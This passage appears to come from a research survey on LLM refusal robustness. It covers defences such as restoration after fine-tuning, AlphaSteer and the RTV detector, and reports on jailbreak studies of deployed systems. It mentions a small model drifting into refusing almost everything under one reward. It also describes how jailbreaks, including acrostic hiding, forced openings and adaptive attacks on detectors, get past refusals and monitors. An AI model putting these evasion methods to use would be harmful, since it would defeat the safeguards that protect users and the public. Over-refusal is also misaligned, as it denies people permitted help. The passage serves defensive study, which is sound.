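A high correlation between losses before and after fine-tuning is weaker evidence than it seems, because it stays the same if every loss shifts by the same amount. If three harmful texts had losses of 8, 9 and 10 before fine-tuning and 6, 7 and 8 afterwards, the correlation would be perfect, although all three had become more likely. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the correlation was 0.994, yet fine-tuning on ordinary instructions raised the rate of harmful replies from 0% to 24.7%.

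The restoration method looks for a change that raises the loss on harmful examples while barely raising it on ordinary ones. The update is

change in weights = H⁻¹ × g

where g is the direction that raises the harmful loss fastest, and H describes how sharply the ordinary loss curves in each direction. Suppose there are only two weights, g = (1, 1), and the ordinary loss curves 100 times as sharply along the first as along the second. With curvatures of 100 and 1, the update is (0.01, 1). It moves almost entirely along the second weight, where it does little damage. For real models, Bach and colleagues approximate H and change only small add-on matrices.

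| Model | Harmful replies before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.4% | 25.5% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.0% | 24.7% | 1.5% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0.0% |

The models kept most of what they had learned from fine-tuning. In Llama-3.1 8B, accuracy on a school mathematics test rose from 72.4% before restoration to 76.5% after it.

Resistance to attacks recovered much less. Forcing the first four tokens of a reply succeeded 63.0% of the time against the restored Llama-3.1 8B, compared with 78.4% before restoration and 47.4% in the original model. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the VISAGE score, which measures the depth of the safety basin, rose from 21.1 to 56.1. The method restores refusals of direct requests almost completely and protects them better against random changes to the weights, but leaves most of the weakness at the start of a reply.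 Training on recoveries targets that weakness more directly.

The main results include no test of over-refusal. This gap matters because the objective makes harmful text less likely without specifying what the model should write instead, and some harmless answers resemble harmful ones.

### Training on both sides of the boundary

Training on examples of both harmful and harmless requests can also move the boundary between them more selectively. López-Ávila and colleagues did this with pairs of political prompts that share a topic but differ in intent. They used a form of self-distillation, in which a model trains on its own replies. They told Qwen3-8B to refuse each harmful prompt, used a second model to check that it had refused, and trained Qwen3-8B to give the same refusal without the instruction. On harmless prompts, they penalised it for moving away from its original predictions.

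Adding the harmless halves of about 5,000 pairs to the training data cut refusals of harmless prompts from 32.94% to 4.16% in a test on 1,539 new pairs. Refusals of harmful prompts also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%. This means the model wrongly refused about 443 fewer harmless prompts and failed to refuse about 64 more harmful ones.

The training therefore improved the boundary, but imperfectly. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the harm the requests could lead to. A developer might accept it for requests about political persuasion but not for requests about biological weapons.

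Where the training replies come from also matters. In one comparison, replacing answers written by another model with Qwen3-8B's own checked answers cut refusals on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2%, though unsafe replies rose slightly. The two sets of answers also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

Harmful prompts can also be missing from the training data because the model fails to produce a usable refusal for them. This happened for 19.88% of harmful prompts with one attempt per prompt, and repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced the share to 0.20%. Discarding the failed prompts would remove examples that may lie nearest the boundary.

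All the pairs are about political persuasion, and the same process generated both the training and test pairs. The results show that a model can learn a finer boundary within one topic, but not how well that boundary would resist jailbreaks.

### Steering harmful prompts and sparing harmless ones

Adding the refusal direction to every prompt stops jailbreaks but also makes a model refuse harmless requests. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, try to avoid this by learning a matrix Δ that produces a different steering vector for each activation h:

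h′ = h + λΔh

where λ sets the strength. They choose Δ so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction r for harmful ones.

Suppose activations have two coordinates, with every harmless prompt giving (x, 0) and a harmful prompt giving (3, 2). A matrix that ignores the first coordinate and multiplies r by half the second adds nothing to the harmless activations and exactly r to the harmful one. In a real model, Sheng and colleagues find the directions along which harmless activations have almost no component, and make Δ depend only on an activation's components along those directions. Activation capping also leaves most ordinary replies unaffected, but it does so with a threshold along one direction.

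The table compares their method with adding the refusal direction to everything. The first results column gives the share of harmful requests that failed, averaged across seven types of jailbreak, and the second gives the share of safe XSTest prompts that the model answered.

| Model | Steering | Jailbreaks stopped | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 48.0% | 92.4% |
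| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal direction for all prompts | 100.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 20.6% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal direction for all prompts | 100.0% | 71.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 95.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 24.7% | 82.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Refusal direction for all prompts | 99.4% | 6.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlphaSteer | 98.2% | 79.2% |

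AlphaSteer stopped nearly as many jailbreaks and caused few additional refusals. Mathematics test scores stayed within two or three points of the original models'. All three models scored zero on mathematics under an earlier method that steers only when a prompt looks harmful, probably because it misclassified the problems as harmful requests.

These results support the idea that activations from many jailbreaks differ from those of harmless prompts even when the model complies. The method should work less well when the difference is small. In Llama, it stopped only 63% of jailbreaks that put the request in a cipher. It could also wrongly steer harmless prompts unlike those used to compute Δ. Sheng and colleagues did not test reasoning models or much larger ones.

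### Avoiding a filter's uncertain zone

Many services add a separate filter that blocks unsafe replies, so the filter's boundary matters too. Ball and Haupt (2026) point out in *Don't Walk the Line* that training a model to get its replies past the filter can push them just inside the filter's limit, where the filter makes the most mistakes.

Let t be the filter's estimate of the probability that a reply is unsafe. Suppose showing the reply is worth 1 − t and blocking it is worth t, so the best threshold is 0.5. The better choice is worth 0.9 at t = 0.1, 0.5 at t = 0.5, and 0.9 at t = 0.9. Ball and Haupt prove that the value of the better choice is always lowest at the threshold if showing a reply never becomes more valuable as t rises, blocking it never becomes less valuable, and the two are equally valuable at the threshold.

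Their method, Boundary Guidance, therefore uses reinforcement learning with the reward

reward = usefulness + |t − 0.5|

The second term favours replies that are clearly safe or clearly unsafe, because the filter can easily block the clearly unsafe ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average harmfulness of the replies that got through the filter fell from 0.19 to 0.04 on a judge's scale where 0 is harmless, and helpfulness hardly changed. Harmfulness also fell in the other three models, which had 0.5, 9 and 14 billion parameters.

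When Ball and Haupt removed the usefulness term, the smallest model began to refuse almost everything, and its helpfulness on harmless prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24. A refusal is clearly safe, so refusing every request is an easy way to stay far from the threshold. The larger models didn't do this, and two of them became slightly more helpful on harmless prompts. Ball and Haupt measured over-refusal with these helpfulness scores rather than a dedicated test such as XSTest.

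The results also depend on the filter's quality. Training Qwen2.5-7B with a 2-billion-parameter filter lowered the model's helpfulness from 2.99 to 2.10. A filter can also misjudge replies that score far from its threshold. If it is confidently wrong about some kind of harm, this training could make those misjudged replies more common.

### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that stops existing jailbreaks may fail against new ones designed to defeat it. JBShield, which detects jailbreaks from two signals in a model's activations, had a reported attack success rate of 0% in some settings. Derya and Sunar found in *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) that attacks designed against this defence succeeded up to 53.4% of the time on Llama-3-8B.

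They then built a detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). For each prompt, it measures the cosine similarity between the activations and the refusal direction at the last five tokens in each of three layers (18, 25 and 32). These 15 numbers form the prompt's fingerprint.

RTV compares the fingerprint f with those of 100 ordinary harmless prompts and 100 direct harmful ones. For each group, it computes the Mahalanobis distance:

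distance = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

where μ is the group's average fingerprint and Σ describes how its numbers vary, separately and together. With a single number, this is just the distance from the average in standard deviations. If a group has an average of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a prompt at 0.35 is 3 away.

The detector takes the smaller of the two distances and flags the prompt if that distance is above a threshold. It doesn't flag a direct harmful request, because the request is close to the harmful group, and the model should refuse it anyway. RTV flags prompts that resemble neither group, so it needs no examples of jailbreaks.

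Derya and Sunar set RTV's threshold so that it would flag about 5% of ordinary prompts. RTV then caught all 164 prompts they had designed against JBShield. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary prompts, it caught 81% of the 164. It also caught every prompt from five of nine standard attacks, but only 72% from one that optimises readable text and 58% from one in which another model keeps rewriting the request.

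They then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its fingerprints and threshold. The best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. In most cases, the attacker could stop the model from refusing but could not also produce a fingerprint that looked ordinary.

Derya and Sunar think these two aims conflict, because suppressing refusal moves the fingerprint away from that of a harmless prompt. The conflict may depend on the attack. Arditi and colleagues found a jailbreak text that made activations look more like those of harmless prompts, at least along the refusal direction. Controlling 15 numbers across three layers at once may be harder.

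An attacker may not need to solve this problem, since repeated rewriting already evaded RTV in 42% of cases without targeting it. Derya and Sunar tested RTV only on Llama-3-8B and only against attackers limited to text. They cite earlier work in which researchers defeated similar detectors by changing the model's input vectors directly.

Blocking every prompt that RTV flags would also cause over-refusal. At a 5% false alarm rate, a service with 100,000 harmless requests a day would block about 5,000 of them. The harmless test prompts were ordinary instructions, so the rate could be higher for prompts like those in XSTest.

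Tests of the training methods have been weaker. Chua and colleagues did not test HARC against attackers who adapt to it, and they exclude attackers who can change the weights. One of the attacks on Huang and colleagues' models uses the model's own token probabilities to improve the attack text. After dropout training, it succeeded no more than 4% of the time. This is encouraging, but the attack was not designed to account for how dropout redistributes refusal.

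Labunets did give the attacker some chance to adapt, by computing a new refusal direction for each retrained model from the same prompts used in the attack. Labunets did not test attacks that remove several directions, and leaves these attacks to future work.

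## How far do these findings apply to the largest deployed systems?

Most of the experiments so far tested attacks on a model running on its own, often with weights that anyone can download. People reach the largest commercial models through a service, which can block a request that the model would have answered. An input classifier, a separate model trained to recognise dangerous requests, can block a prompt before the main model replies. An output classifier can stop the reply. The developer can also limit some uses to customers it has vetted, and monitor accounts for repeated jailbreak attempts.

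Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows how much these additions can matter. The two products, released on 9 November 2026, use the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards. A question about a software vulnerability could therefore fall inside Fable's refusal region but outside Mythos's.

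### Model refusals and system refusals

With classifiers on both sides of the model, a harmful answer has to get past three barriers:

P(harmful answer reaches the user) = P(prompt passes) × P(model complies, given that the prompt passed) × P(reply passes, given both)

Suppose the input classifier lets through 20% of an attacker's prompts, the model complies with half of those, and the output classifier misses 10% of the harmful replies. The attack success rate is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1%. A model that complied 1% of the time and had no classifiers would give the same figure, so a test of the whole system can't show how reliably the model itself refuses.

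The barriers can also fail together. A disguise that hides the harm from the input classifier may hide it from the model too. If the input classifier still lets through only 20% of the prompts, but the model complies with 90% of those and the output classifier misses half of the disguised replies, the success rate rises to 9%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent, in coding and computer-use settings, without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with harmless and dual-use security tasks, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Yet Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, and it rates the model's cyber safeguards as about as robust as those on Fable 5.1. Because these were different tests, they don't measure how much the safeguards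 add, but they do show that a developer can report strong protection for a system whose model refuses malicious requests less often than its predecessors did. Protection against malicious requests that no classifier covers still depends on the model's own refusals.

Developers can also change a system's refusals after release. In July 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new classifier on Fable 5 blocked a jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls in over 99% of cases. The figure doesn't show how well the classifier would block other techniques. Even with a 1% failure rate, repeated attempts raise the chance of a success, so the classifier's value depends partly on what happens to people who keep trying. If monitoring closed an account after ten attempts, for example, an attacker would have less than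 a 10% chance of a success with each account.

Classifiers add wrongful refusals to those the model makes itself. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while the company worked to reduce its classifiers' false positives. Its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists an earlier update to Fable 5's biology safeguards that substantially reduced their false positives. A test such as XSTest would miss these wrongful refusals if researchers ran it on the model without its classifiers.

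### A trace of refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Outsiders can rarely examine a commercial model's internals, so the best evidence about them comes from a developer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using features that are easier to interpret, much like the transcoders in Swain and Dutta's study. For each prompt, they drew a separate graph of which features activated which others and how these led to the next token. They then tested parts of the graph by suppressing or strengthening features in the original model.

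In one ordinary refusal, a user asked for an advertisement for a dangerous mixture of cleaning products. Features for that danger activated more general features for harmful requests, which then activated features for refusing. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned about specific dangers as a base model, and that later training connected them to a general category of harmful requests. This agrees with Weng and colleagues' comparison of base and instruct models.

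Researchers traced a jailbreak in Claude 3.5 Haiku that hid a dangerous word in the first letters of other words and asked how to make what the word named. The model spelled out the word, gave some of the information and then refused to continue.

The graph suggests that the refusal came late because the model did not at first recognise the request as harmful. It copied each letter to the output along a separate path, and the paths came together only in the word it wrote. Until then, it had no active representation of the dangerous object to trigger its features for harmful requests. A detector like Latent Guard, which reads only the prompt, would probably have missed the harmful request too.

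Once the word was part of the reply, the model could process it like any other text. But it had already begun to follow the instruction, and features that keep a sentence grammatical and consistent favoured continuing. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the model detected that the request was dangerous well before it was able to stop complying. The refusal came at the start of a new sentence, where changing course no longer broke the grammar.

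Within a few sentences, Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to recognise the harmful request had become a failure to refuse it. Chua and colleagues saw a related pattern in Llama-3.1-8B with requests disguised as code. Kwon found that forced openings work through a model's tendency to continue a text. The pull to finish a sentence is similar, except that here the model wrote the opening itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku did refuse partway through its reply, so its safety training was not entirely shallow. An output classifier could have stopped the reply earlier, because it has no sentence to finish.

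A similar prompt, which gave the letters of the word in order and separated by spaces, failed. Claude 3.5 Haiku joined the letters, recognised the word and refused from the first token. The trace of this refusal looked much like the trace for a direct request, but some features had misleading interpretations because the examples used to label them covered too narrow a range of text.

Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also doesn't explain why attention heads attend where they do, so it could miss a head like the "gate" Frank found in Qwen3-8B. The jailbreak trace follows a single prompt in a small model from 2024. It is good evidence that this sequence of events can happen in a production model, but not of how common it is.

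### How much effort it takes to break a frontier system

Tests of deployed systems usually look for a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many requests. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes such tests at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The institute counts a jailbreak as universal only if it gets past the safeguards and lets the user carry out a harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model. Davies contrasts this with getting a model to say something toxic once. His team has tested most leading developers' systems, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

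By December 2025, the team had broken every system it had tested, though jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Over six months, the time needed to jailbreak some models rose 42-fold, from 10 minutes to 7 hours. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar figure, a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, but only for certain categories of malicious request. UKTN (2025) also noted that protection varied between companies.

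These times describe skilled attackers who have practised on earlier systems. A beginner might need much longer, or only minutes once somebody had published a working method. The times were much shorter outside the subjects that developers protect most. Larsen also found large differences between subjects in small models, but in a deployed system such differences may come from classifiers as well as training.

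More recent results show that experts can still jailbreak strong systems within a working day. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reports that Davies's team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. In another case, an unnamed system first refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture, then gave a full recipe after thousands of automated prompts, a failure that a test with one attempt per request would have missed.

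For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI attacked four systems with the same automated toolkit, using several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. These were whole systems, whose safeguards can include refusal training, filters and monitors that read a model's reasoning. FAR.AI measures effort by estimating how much money an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain.

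| System | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for cyber, $58 for one that worked in every domain |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

All four systems now have successors, so the ranking may be out of date, but it still shows how widely leading models of about the same period can differ. The strongest systems cost at least 240 times as much to break as Grok 4.5. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found was to a known class of attack that other developers already have defences against.

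The costs are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, applying real expertise produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, and it describes the result for the two strongest systems as a lower bound on their vulnerability rather than proof that they are secure.

The three-quarters rule also means that a model can give many harmful answers even when no universal jailbreak has been found. A jailbreak that worked on 70% of requests in a domain would not count as universal. Neither would three jailbreaks that each worked independently on half of the requests, but an attacker who tried all three would get answers to 87.5% of them.

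These measurements are hard to combine. The UK institute reports hours of expert work, FAR.AI reports the cost of an automated search, and Anthropic reports whether anyone found a jailbreak above a certain severity. None is the kind of attack success rate that studies of open models report, and all three depend on safeguards outside the model.

### What should carry over from smaller models

The strongest reason to expect the findings to carry over is that larger models share the basic design of smaller ones. They also write one token at a time, and developers also use example replies and rewards to teach them to refuse. Larger models therefore have the conditions that seem to produce a separate harm signal, a push towards refusal words, and a pull to continue the current sentence. The Claude 3.5 Haiku trace showed versions of all three in a commercial model.

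Some findings about model internals also hold in larger models. Removing a single refusal direction stopped about two thirds of the refusals in a model with 320 billion parameters.

More capable models do not seem to be automatically more resistant to jailbreaks. Davies found that scores on capability tests accounted for less than 10% of the variation in models' resistance (R² = 0.097). He attributes the improvement in resistance to engineering work on safety. The weak relationship makes it less likely that the weaknesses of small models simply disappear in more capable ones. But the comparison can't separate a model's own refusals from the protection around it, and a developer's investment in classifiers could hide a relationship between capability and resistance.

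Davies also reports that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. Someone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's classifiers and can alter its weights. A closed model might refuse no more reliably if attackers had the same access, so the difference does not establish that experiments on open models exaggerate how fragile refusals are.

These effects are much more likely to exist in the largest deployed systems than to be the same size there. The strongest attention heads in Frank's study had less effect in larger models, and Kwon's forced opening stopped fewer refusals in Qwen2.5-7B than in the 1.5B version. Neither trend can be extrapolated to models many times larger, but both are reasons not to assume that one head or a few forced words would have as much effect in those models.

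At least one result from smaller models has failed to carry over to a frontier model. Jailbreaks often made weaker models' answers much worse, but Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 lost little accuracy when jailbroken. At the same success rate, jailbreaks of a frontier model are therefore more dangerous than jailbreaks of a small one.

The findings may also not apply to the many leading models that reason at length before they answer, because most of the internal experiments used models that reply at once. The point at which refusal is settled varies among reasoning models, so results about the first words of a reply may apply to the first words of the reasoning in some models and to neither in others. A deployed system can also monitor the reasoning before any answer reaches the user.

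Safety training has changed as well. Researchers have mostly studied the activations of models trained to choose between refusing and answering. After safe-completion training, a direction computed from refusals might capture less of what keeps a model safe. Developers may also have trained their models to recover from harmful openings or resist known jailbreaks, in which case a weakness measured in Llama 2 could be mostly gone from those models.

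These doubts are hard to resolve from outside because developers of commercial systems normally keep the activations and weights private. Outside researchers can send prompts and show that a roleplay jailbreak works, but they can't check whether the model represented the request as harmful, or whether restoring a weakened signal would bring the refusal back.

On this evidence, the general mechanisms probably carry over: models can detect harm without refusing, and text they have already written can suppress a refusal. It would be unsafe to assume that the same layers, number of components or success rates apply. Sending the same prompts to Fable and Mythos would help show how much of a refusal comes from the safeguards that differ between them. Finding out what happens inside the model they share would still require steering and ablation, which only Anthropic or researchers it gave access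 to could do.
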